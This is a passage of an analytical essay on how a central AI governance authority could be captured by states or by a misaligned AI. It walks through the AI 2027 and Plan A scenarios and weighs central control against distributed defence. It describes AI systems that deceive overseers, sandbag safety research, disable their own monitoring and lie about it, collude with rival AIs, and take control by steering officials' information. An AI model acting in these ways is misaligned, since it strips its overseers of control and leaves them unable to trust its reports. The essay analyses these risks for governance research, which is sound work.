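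A similar breach happened on a larger scale in the United States. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had broken into several telecom companies. The hackers had stolen call records and listened to a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information related to court-ordered surveillance, which could help a foreign state learn whom American investigators were watching. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that the hackers might have had access to the wiretap systems for months or longer.

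The intruders did not take over the phone company in either country, and most of its staff carried on as usual. An AI authority could suffer the same kind of partial capture. Its inspectors would collect detailed information about what every large data center was doing, and a spy who could read their files might gain a great deal without controlling the authority's decisions.

The Greek intrusion ended because another company's messages went missing and a foreign manufacturer investigated, and the Soviet coup ended partly because Boris Yeltsin's Russian government openly resisted it. In both cases, people whom the captors did not control helped end the capture. These are only two cases, but they fit Bostrom's list of what a world order without outsiders would lack.

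### Pressure on international bodies

International organisations have few secrets or weapons to steal, so people trying to capture them usually aim to influence their decisions. Cihon and colleagues treat the World Health Organization's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic as an established case of capture, but this is disputed. Some of the organisation's expert advisers had received money from manufacturers of flu medicines. An independent review committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised how the organisation handled conflicts of interest. At most, the companies gained some influence over advice for part of one pandemic.

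The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a clearer case, and one closer to an AI inspectorate. In April 2002 its member states dismissed the director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States. American officials accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said they wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The United States had used the organisation's own voting procedure to remove its head, though it did not gain control of the whole organisation.

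The International Atomic Energy Agency held out better under similar pressure. In March 2003 its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. This contradicted the United States, the agency's most powerful member, two weeks before it went to war. The United States later opposed giving ElBaradei a third term but found too little support, and the agency's board reappointed him in 2005.

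So an inspectorate can stay independent even when a superpower wants a different answer. But the IAEA's record is probably a poor guide to how a stronger authority would do. Its findings did not stop the invasion, and the United States could ignore the agency instead of capturing it. An authority that could shut down American data centers would be much harder to ignore.

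## How a capable AI could capture a central authority

In Forethought's coup scenarios, people give the orders and AI systems carry them out. An AI might also take over a central authority for its own purposes. This possibility is awkward for supporters of centralization, because they want an authority mainly to stop such an AI.

To stop any dangerous AI on Earth, a central authority would have to know where the large data centers are and be able to close them. A rogue AI would want control of that system to protect itself from being shut down and to use it against competitors. It would not need to be malicious to want this, since almost any long-term goal is easier to pursue with plenty of compute and no danger of a shutdown.

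A rogue AI might not need much from the authority. People who capture an authority usually want it to act for them, such as by closing a rival's data centers, but a rogue AI could gain a great deal if the authority merely took no action against one particular system.

The authority would probably also need AI to do its work. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. That is as much thinking as about 15 million people could do working nonstop, and no human inspectorate could check it all. The obvious solution is to have other AI systems check it, such as the automated auditors that Barnett and colleagues suggest.

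If the AI systems that report to a central authority's officials are misaligned, or if another AI can influence them, the officials who rely on those reports may lose control without any open conflict. They would keep their titles and go on signing orders, while the AI in effect decided which orders reached them. Perhaps no one would ever realise what had happened.

The strength of this argument depends on what the authority does. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose mostly involves finding chips and preventing large training runs, which people can do with fairly simple tools. The halt would also keep AI from becoming much better at manipulating its overseers. An authority that lets AI advance under supervision, as in Plan A, would depend on AI much more because it has to judge systems that are increasingly hard for people to understand.

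In his July 2025 blog post *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote that top-down defences "could easily be subverted by a powerful AI and turned into its offense". For example, a system for finding hidden data centers could help a rogue AI find the computers its opponents were using.

Buterin gives this point only one sentence and describes his arguments as speculative. He also does not reject every central measure, and thinks the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI would probably involve a treaty on the most advanced hardware. But he opposes relying on one dominant power or one dominant AI, because people would have no countermeasures left if it turned out to be misaligned.

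### How control could pass to an AI

An AI could persuade or deceive the people in charge without superhuman charm. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their scenario would still make sense if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials act on the evidence they see, so an AI that controls much of that evidence can lead careful people to the wrong decision. Officials are safer if some of their information comes from people or systems the AI cannot reach.

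Biased advice can sway decisions without containing a false statement, because the adviser chooses which options to present and which risks to stress. Each recommendation might be defensible, so the bias would show up only as a pattern across many decisions, and detecting it could require a second adviser of similar ability. An AI could pick up such a bias in training without anyone, including the AI itself, intending it.

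If the authority's software is compromised, officials may make the right decision and still fail to carry it out, or they may see false information about what the machines are doing. In the Athens wiretapping case, the intruders altered the commands that technicians would have used to find them. Those intruders had to break in, but an AI that wrote and maintained the authority's software would already have access.

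Governments could also formally delegate power to an AI, perhaps because it was faster or seemed more impartial than they were. People could at least debate that decision beforehand. But delegation can happen gradually, as officials who have approved many good recommendations stop reading new ones closely. By that point, a legal requirement for human approval would offer little protection.

### AI 2027 and Consensus-1

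The "race" ending of AI 2027 involves all of these routes. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the press, the White House sets up an oversight committee of government officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

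Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop the project. Older models still monitor it, but some are too weak to understand it, and Agent-4 is helping it. By the end of the year, powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders have access to Agent-5, and most people with access talk to it for hours every day.

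In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain and the government have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it works through existing institutions instead. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities almost always grant it.

Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, understands what is going on, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. It is also misaligned, and the two systems agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries respond by giving their AI a larger military role.

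In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. Their two AI systems propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that would pursue the success of both countries. Under international monitoring, the United States ceremoniously switches its chips over to the new system. But Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. It waits until its position is secure, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

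The inspectors in this story can confirm that the chips are running Consensus-1, but not what its goals are. Kokotajlo and colleagues think a similar exchange could work well if people had already solved alignment. The two sides would gradually replace their old systems and check each other's progress. Neither would have to trust the other, because the new AI would enforce the treaty on both, even searching for data centers that its own side had hidden. The fatal mistake in the scenario is using this method before anyone can tell whether an AI is aligned.

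Consensus-1 is less useful as an example of how centralization causes capture, because the American and Chinese AIs captured the two governments before creating the joint authority. According to the scenario, humans probably last had a plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, when the two countries were still rivals with separate AI systems. The merger removed the last possible rival, but the rivalry had not prevented the capture.

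None of this is evidence that such a takeover will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they compare guessing the strategy of such capable systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The takeover in the scenario also depends on many steps going the AI's way, including a committee vote that would have tied if one member had switched sides. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same.

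### Plan A's deliberate handover

In AI 2027, the AIs have to trick people into giving up control, whereas in Plan A governments give some of it up on purpose. Around 2040, when people are very certain that their AI systems are fully aligned, they hand over what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Humans keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make everyday decisions. But an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles, and it refuses if somebody attempts a coup or tries to launch them for no reason.

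The handover is meant to protect against rivals who might break a deal and reckless leaders who might start a nuclear war. An AI that everyone could trust would prevent both, which is much the same benefit Bostrom sees in a good singleton.

An AI with "final say" over nuclear launches would be far less dangerous if it could only block a launch than if it could also order one. The Soviet plotters of 1991 took Gorbachev's nuclear terminal but could not use the weapons themselves, and a similar limit on an AI would be valuable. Describing the AI as one that "controls the nuclear missiles" suggests that it could both block and order launches.

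Plan A sets demanding conditions for the years before the handover:

- The AIs work in guarded data centers. The connections are so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices.
- AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the AIs do and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors. Teams of people, along with AIs that pretend to be misaligned, constantly test the defences.
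- Developers keep the AIs' written reasoning readable. Researchers also create some misaligned models under very strict controls to see how they behave.
- People first use the AIs to develop systems that will do alignment research honestly. They then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem, ideally ending with a new kind of AI whose alignment they can prove mathematically.
- Even after the handover, the AIs do not rush to build superintelligence, which requires stronger proof of safety. If they say they need until 2100, people should give them until 2100.

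In a 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. This may be politically difficult, because Plan A's team gives the deal about an even chance of dissolving or badly deteriorating by 2040. Officials who were almost sure their AI was aligned would therefore be tempted to hand power to it while the deal still held.

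The hardest part is knowing when the AI is ready to be given power. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this to the problem King Lear faced when he had to decide, before abdicating, how much power to give each of his daughters. An AI might behave well while humans are in control and differently once it is in control, and nobody can cleanly test this in advance. Guarded data centers limit what a misaligned AI can do before the handover, but nobody can learn from them how it would behave without guards.

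Kokotajlo calls the resulting mistakes "hidden failures". A sufficiently intelligent AI might realise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and hide this until it no longer has to. He estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, but does not say how much of that comes from a mistaken handover. According to *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026), the team worries most about a harmful AI design getting through every safeguard. The team still considers Plan A safer than the present race, in which Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control.

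If the judgment that the AI was aligned were badly wrong, governments would have openly agreed to give a rogue AI control of the world's most dangerous weapons. They would have great difficulty taking the weapons back, because people could no longer use those weapons to force the AI to comply. A smaller error could also last. For example, an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of what counts as a coup might block a legitimate revolution a century later.

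Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), describes the handover as something people hopefully get right on the first try. He reports that Nate Soares of MIRI thinks humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks Plan A is worth attempting mainly because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who critiqued drafts of the plan, wants a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that the plan's team would prefer one too.

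One member of the AI Futures Project thinks that, by this stage, people should mostly leave the remaining philosophical problems to the AIs. He admits that AIs may not become competent enough for this by default and that making them so may be very difficult. He wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

Plan A's happy ending also looks uncomfortably like the arrival of Consensus-1. Astral Codex Ten predicts that different countries may give their AIs different values, and that the AIs will then settle conflicts through bargaining humans cannot understand. In both stories, people grow more prosperous while capable AI systems negotiate on their behalf. The outcomes differ because the AIs in Plan A are aligned, which people would have to establish before handing over power.

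### A state that no longer needs its people

An authority could also slip out of human control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run the economy, and staff the army and civil service. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI did all this work, elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

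Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on AI instead of its citizens to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. AI could have a broader effect because it would replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. It could also predict and prevent unrest, which would remove the threat of revolution.

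Capture can happen without anyone planning it. A country that keeps humans in its army and civil service may fall behind one that automates them, so each government has a reason to automate further. Politicians ask AI what laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what existing laws mean, while remaining nominally in charge. In the extreme case, the state pursues its own survival and treats its citizens as a hindrance.

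Compensating people for lost jobs could weaken their political position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state gains economic leverage over citizens who live on government payments. In Plan A, for example, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People are extremely rich by today's standards, but the government could presumably manage without them. Kokotajlo warns that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

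A central AI authority would be even less dependent on the public. It would get its money and staff from member states, so ordinary people could influence it only through their own governments. If those governments stopped answering to their citizens, the authority would too, even if it fully complied with its founding treaty. However, an agreement that reduced military competition would remove one of the main pressures to automate the state.

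*Gradual Disempowerment* is a conceptual argument, and its historical comparison has exceptions. Norway has large oil revenues but remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Retired people in many countries do little paid work and live partly on state pensions, yet politicians court them because they vote. These examples suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness, but they do not show that rights would survive if almost nobody were useful to the state, because retired people live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves.

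### Evidence from experiments and incidents

Nobody has observed an AI capturing a government or an international body, but researchers have evidence about some of the abilities and behaviours that capture would require.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in the studies, which covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues. A conversation with an AI changed people's views about 40 to 50 per cent more than a short written message from the same AI. Extra training in persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and different instructions by up to 27 per cent.

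The most persuasive combination moved opinion by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

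These are substantial effects for a single conversation, but changing a survey answer is much easier than changing an official's decision. Most participants had little at stake and nobody to consult. An official has colleagues, rivals and staff who can check an AI's claims, which should help against an AI that persuades by supplying doubtful facts. This protection would weaken if the staff used the same AI to check them. An AI adviser would also have months to build trust, which no experiment on this scale has tested.

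There is also evidence of AI undermining oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). In November, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16 per cent in matched tasks presented as capabilities research, without disclosing that its work on the safety tasks was worse (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, 2026).

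The November result resembles a small part of AI 2027, in which Agent-4 secretly does poor work on alignment research that might expose it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which is a problem for any authority that plans to use AI to monitor AI. But the company associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work and did not find the exact cause, so the result is not evidence of a plan to gain power. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the October cases either, though it thought they might be a benign kind of over-persistence. Those agents weakened monitoring at a single company, which published the cases itself.

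To capture an institution, an AI would have to pursue a goal for months or years, across many copies and software updates. It would have to mislead people with different interests and sources of information, and recover when some of them became suspicious. The experiments and incidents show that AI can change opinions and sometimes weakens or evades oversight, but not that any current system can combine these abilities into a campaign to control a government.

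### Would separate governments be any safer?

Supporters of a central authority can reasonably reply that an AI clever enough to capture a world authority could probably defeat separate governments too, so centralization might change very little. AI 2027 fits this argument well, because the American and Chinese governments both lose control to their own AIs before they agree to anything.

Separate governments could even make the AI's task easier. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the US government shuts Agent-4 down, but Chinese hackers have already stolen a copy with Agent-4's secret help. Agent-4 later releases itself on the internet and tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It offers to help them catch up. The offer appeals to these governments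 because they fear being left behind, and they would have less reason to consider it if they were under one trusted authority.

The same scenario shows an advantage of having several developers. The American government has a competitor's AI, Elara-3, examine Agent-4, which helps it discover that Agent-4 is probably misaligned. Agent-4 is more capable than Elara-3 and tampers with its own records, so the results are ambiguous, but they are enough to persuade the president to shut it down. If a single world project had built the only advanced AI, there might have been no comparable system to test it.

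The reply is strongest for an AI so capable that it almost never fails. Suppose it has a 99 per cent chance of capturing any one government, and each attempt is independent. It would still have about a 90 per cent chance of capturing all of ten governments. If its chance with each government were 50 per cent, its chance of capturing all ten would be about 0.1 per cent, while its chance of capturing a single authority that was equally easy to capture would be 50 per cent. Centralization could therefore matter a great deal while AI is capable enough to threaten an institution but still often fails.

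That advantage depends on the governments being independent. If all ten relied on the same AI for advice and security, one hidden flaw could compromise them all. An AI also might not need to capture all ten. In AI 2027, controlling the two governments with the most advanced AI is enough.

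## Whether many independent defenders would do better than one authority

An AI that could capture one government might fail to capture nine others, but that helps only if the nine can protect themselves. Vitalik Buterin thinks they could. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he accepts the scenario's timeline for superhuman AI for the sake of argument, but he finds the story inconsistent. People in it can expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet a year later they have no defence against the diseases an AI releases to kill them.

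### What the defenders would need

Buterin names three conditions for a successful defence against an attacking AI. Local bodies must run physical security, including protection against drones and disease, and the AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not have so much control over what people read and hear that nobody wants to defend themselves.

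He thinks local control of security could grow or shrink. Some police forces today answer to a national command and others to a city, and AI will force governments to rebuild all of them. They "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", or they could choose open-source technology that they develop locally.

His plan against disease combines filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, and new treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, early warning threefold and better immunity 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He gives the total as 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

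That is true only near the top of his range. Without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others by the usual estimate. An 18-fold cut brings this to one or fewer, so the disease dies out. A tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading. An engineered virus could also be worse than measles. But Buterin thinks much better figures are achievable, and his argument does not require complete protection. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

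Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. In the short run, an attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding bugs would find plenty, but once everyone has such tools, developers can run them before releasing software. He expects bugs to survive mainly where security matters little or where the programmers were unsure what they wanted. He offers thin evidence for this trend, a chart of falling bug rates that he had an AI research tool compile. His argument against Kokotajlo's team is better. If a hundred million superintelligent AIs cannot produce secure code for critical systems, they are much less powerful than the team's scenario supposes.

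Buterin would give people a personal AI that runs on their own device and serves their interests, to protect them from manipulation. It could work even if it were slightly less intelligent than the AI used to persuade them, because the person and the adviser would work together. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links and rumours. Buterin doubts that everyone would have a good adviser in time, but thinks politicians, civil servants and some programmers could. Many of the ones he knows already consult several AIs.

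All of this requires people outside the leading AI project to have AI that is nearly as good. Buterin therefore wants wide access to AI, and he thinks that if his arguments are right, opposing open-weight models or racing to beat China becomes more dangerous. But he does not want to speed up the most advanced systems, even as open source. He writes that superintelligence would be safer in ten years than in three, and safer still in thirty.

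He supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware, so his position is less decentralized than it first appears. The technology that secures chips against attackers would also help inspectors verify compliance with such a treaty. He worries most that armed forces and their contractors, whom he considers the main source of risk, would get an exemption.

Buterin wants defence to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves", which means focusing more on protecting potential victims and less on pursuing every attacker. Pursuing attackers worldwide, as in the surveillance Bostrom describes, takes a single dominant power. Without one, each country's tools for pursuing attackers look like a threat to its neighbours, and a capable AI might take over those tools.

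### When armour is not enough

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point, and other researchers joined in. He agrees with much of it, including that more time would help defenders, that hostility to open source becomes riskier, and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. When there is a choice, he would also rather protect potential victims than pursue attackers.

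Independent defenders sometimes have no workable defence. Kokotajlo points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because it is not feasible to give everyone enough body armour. He thinks superintelligence is similar. The world might survive if some weaker AIs were misaligned, but the most powerful ones at any given time have to be aligned.

Defences that prevent a quick defeat may not prevent a slow one. In his example, France's power grid and networks can resist a superintelligent hacker, so the country survives the opening attack. It would still have to defeat the robots and drones that an AI could build with the combined industry of the United States and China.

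Buterin would answer that no single AI should ever control all those robots. Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, suggests that the US military could buy its AI from several companies so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo thinks this would be possible but that the government would not do it, because it would slow the country down in its race with China and because officials in the scenario have already decided that their AI is trustworthy.

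Kokotajlo also fears that the defenders' AI would lose if it were six months behind the attacker's. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks defenders could be safe even if they were six months behind. A superintelligence might design a weapon very quickly, but factories and power plants take years to build, which could give defenders time to catch up. If he is right, it would be enough for one laboratory to solve alignment even if the others failed, and merging them all into a single project would lose that chance. His argument is weaker for attacks that need little construction, such as hacking or a virus.

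Kokotajlo would prefer countries to govern AI development together. When asked for an alternative to a dominant AI, he said such an arrangement would be a hegemon only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one, "not in the really dangerous sense". The Security Council can authorise force, but it has no army and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so anyone who seized control of the council itself would gain very little.

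Noah Weinberger, a political science student, answered, however, that the vetoes make a binding AI treaty very unlikely, since each permanent member uses its veto to protect itself and its allies. Such a council would be a poor target for an AI, but it might also be unable to stop an American or Chinese project whose government objected.

### Who would build the defences?

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted the general idea that defensive AI will keep ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, before chatbots began to bring on delusions, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of them. He added that even after Covid-19, governments had not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in fast defences.

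Companies developed Covid vaccines in under a year, but only after the virus had spread around the world. Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures are unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world. He claims only that if technology advances as fast as *AI 2027* supposes, defences could advance as well. He identifies a gap in the scenario but doesn't show that anyone would pay for the filters.

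Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised what seems to be the most serious difficulty. In the scenario, AIs would have to invent the defensive technology, and all the best AIs are on the same side. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Kokotajlo makes the same point about personal advisers. No other company in the scenario has an AI that is both nearly as capable and trustworthy, and American leaders would be unlikely to rely on a Chinese one.

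Davidson answered that developers might be able to detect the sabotage. They could ask the AI for the fifty most promising defences and ask human experts to make their own list. If the experts thought of a good defence that the AI had left out, the developers would have a reason to suspect the AI of holding back, and could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo replied with a comparison to OpenAI. Many people want to keep the company from gaining unaccountable power, and experts could list ten reforms it should make. He says it is quite plausibly making none of them, and hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intent. An AI could likewise fund showy defence projects and neglect the ones that would work. Some employees would conclude that it was hostile, but they could not convince the rest.

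Finnveden thought the comparison underestimated the employees, because if everyone at a company wanted defences, their influence over its AI would be more like the influence the US government and all of civil society have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo granted this; he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior staff who did not. So the disagreement is largely about whether the people in charge would already be suspicious of the AI. Davidson himself thinks a company would be unlikely to make the effort.

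### Would rival AIs check each other or join forces?

Several competing AIs protect people only if they keep competing. Finnveden thinks that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained.

One reader suggested that an AI might do better by helping people defeat its two rivals, in return for, say, 80 per cent of all future resources, than by sharing with both rivals. Another reader, Thane Ruthenis, replied that humans could neither verify nor enforce such a deal. Ruthenis argued that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them, and that it could rig any tool it gave them for checking its promises.

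Davidson pointed out that AIs would also have trouble trusting each other. Each would know that the others were planning to break the law and deceive their owners, and successful revolutionaries often turn on one another. A single informer could expose the rest. People, unlike these AIs, can offer contracts that courts will uphold.

Finnveden agrees that people should try to make such offers, but he thinks the chance that they would is under 50 per cent, even if generous offers would prevent a takeover. He also expects the AIs to make sure that each keeps some bargaining power afterwards and that none has to rely on another's word. He thinks people probably could not judge which AI was telling the truth once the AIs passed some level of ability. Davidson can imagine simpler evidence, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its data center.

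The evidence from real systems is slight. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which models from several developers acted to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers offered several explanations, including patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents. None of these explanations involves the models planning to divide the world.

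The AI Futures Project's scenario with several rival AIs includes both outcomes. The stolen copy of Agent-4 and China's leading AI, both misaligned, form a kind of merger in which each depends on the other, so neither can seize power alone. Later they estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and decide to bargain with the aligned American AI, Elara-3. Elara-3 accepts a deal that leaves Earth alone and gives them three quarters of the rest of the universe.

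The AIs hold back because an attack would probably fail, which is the deterrence Buterin describes. This deterrence also has a large downside. Elara-3's side would probably have won a war, but it had more to lose from one, and the misaligned AIs exploited that. Kokotajlo found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic".

### One failure or twenty

Some kinds of protection are only as good as their weakest part, while others are as good as their best part. If each family on a low island maintains the sea wall in front of its own land, everybody floods when water comes over the lowest stretch. But if several batteries fire at a single incoming missile, one hit is enough. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, treated these as two rules for how individual efforts add up to a public good.

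A simple model shows how much depends on which rule applies to AI. Suppose that there are twenty governments, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance of failing to stop a rogue AI on its territory. If one failure is enough for a worldwide catastrophe, the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.33,

or about 33 per cent. If the catastrophe happens only when all twenty fail, the risk is 0.02<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>34</sup>, which is negligible.

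Suppose a central authority replaced the twenty governments, with a 10 per cent chance of being captured and certain success otherwise. It would be much safer than twenty separate governments if one failure is fatal, and much more dangerous if all of them have to fail. All of these figures are invented. People who argue about central control often disagree because they have different rules in mind for how many failures it takes to cause disaster. Bostrom's examples mostly follow the weakest-link rule, since one city-destroying plotter or one careless laboratory is enough. Buterin hopes for a world in which the survivors of an attack can fight back.

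If one government's failure is enough to cause disaster, the single authority is much safer than the twenty governments. It could fail to act in a quarter of emergencies, on top of its risk of capture, and still be about as safe as they are. Each government would have to reduce its own chance of failure to about 0.5 per cent to match an authority that always acted.

But the authority's advantage depends on a single failure being enough to cause a catastrophe. If it takes two, the risk with separate governments falls from 33 per cent to 6 per cent, below the authority's 10. If it takes three, the risk is 0.7 per cent. Defences would therefore only have to be good enough for the other countries to contain a single failure, not for one surviving country to save the world.

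The model also leaves out differences in the governments' importance. A failure in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity, would be far worse than one in a country with hardly any. An attacker can also choose its method as well as its target. The AI Futures Project's scenario ends with the warning that if attack is easier than defence in any critical field, such as biology or hacking, a misaligned AI can concentrate on that field. Twenty countries with excellent computer security but no protection against disease would all be vulnerable to the same biological attack.

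### Failures with a shared cause

The risk that all twenty governments fail is tiny only if their failures are independent. Engineers have often dealt with systems that were less independent than they looked. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls it a "common-cause failure" when two or more components fail at around the same time because of "a single shared cause and coupling mechanism". The coupling mechanism is whatever connects the components, such as a shared design or maintenance crew.

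These failures matter most where there are many backups. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says they can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and gives the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. In another case, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, both the main and backup supplies of water to the steam generators failed.

Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that all twenty governments fail together, perhaps because they all rely on the same compromised AI. The table compares the risk with and without this shared cause.

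| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Twenty independent governments | With a 5 per cent shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 2 | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 6% |
| All 20 | almost zero | 5% |

When all twenty governments have to fail, almost all the risk comes from the shared cause, and adding a hundred more governments that used the same AI would not reduce it. The total risk is 5 per cent, half the authority's 10, so distributed defence is safer until the chance of a shared failure reaches 10 per cent. But when two failures are enough, the shared cause makes the separate governments slightly more dangerous than the authority.

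Independent defenders can fail together if they rely on the same protective software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at once. These organizations had separate owners and managers but had bought the same security software.

Using AI from different companies would help only if the systems made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even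 when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with twenty employers, which resembles the case of the twenty governments. Each employer interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If the employers ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used an AI model picked at random, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job rather than wrongly rejected. Still, having twenty employers decide separately protected applicants much less than might be expected.

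Shared mistakes are also a problem when one company's AI inspects another's. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others and found that it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rose and fell exactly together. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and the shared transformer design. However, some correlation is unavoidable with this measure, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

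Whether models agree suspiciously often depends on how often they would be expected to agree anyway. Jo (2026) shows in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that conclusions about excessive similarity can change drastically with the choice of this baseline. If some questions are harder than others, two unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones.

This objection offers defenders little comfort, because if twenty countries' AI systems all miss an attack, it goes undetected whatever the reason. Jo's point matters more for choosing a remedy. If the systems fail together because they have the same training data, buying more varied AI would help. If they fail because the attack is hard to detect, governments need better detectors, or safeguards that do not depend on AI, such as air filters and paper records.

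All of these results concern unintentional mistakes on tests, and many of the models tested are now old. Nobody has measured how often hidden disloyalty would appear in several companies' AI systems at once. Demski suspects this could be common, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data.

### Which facts would decide it

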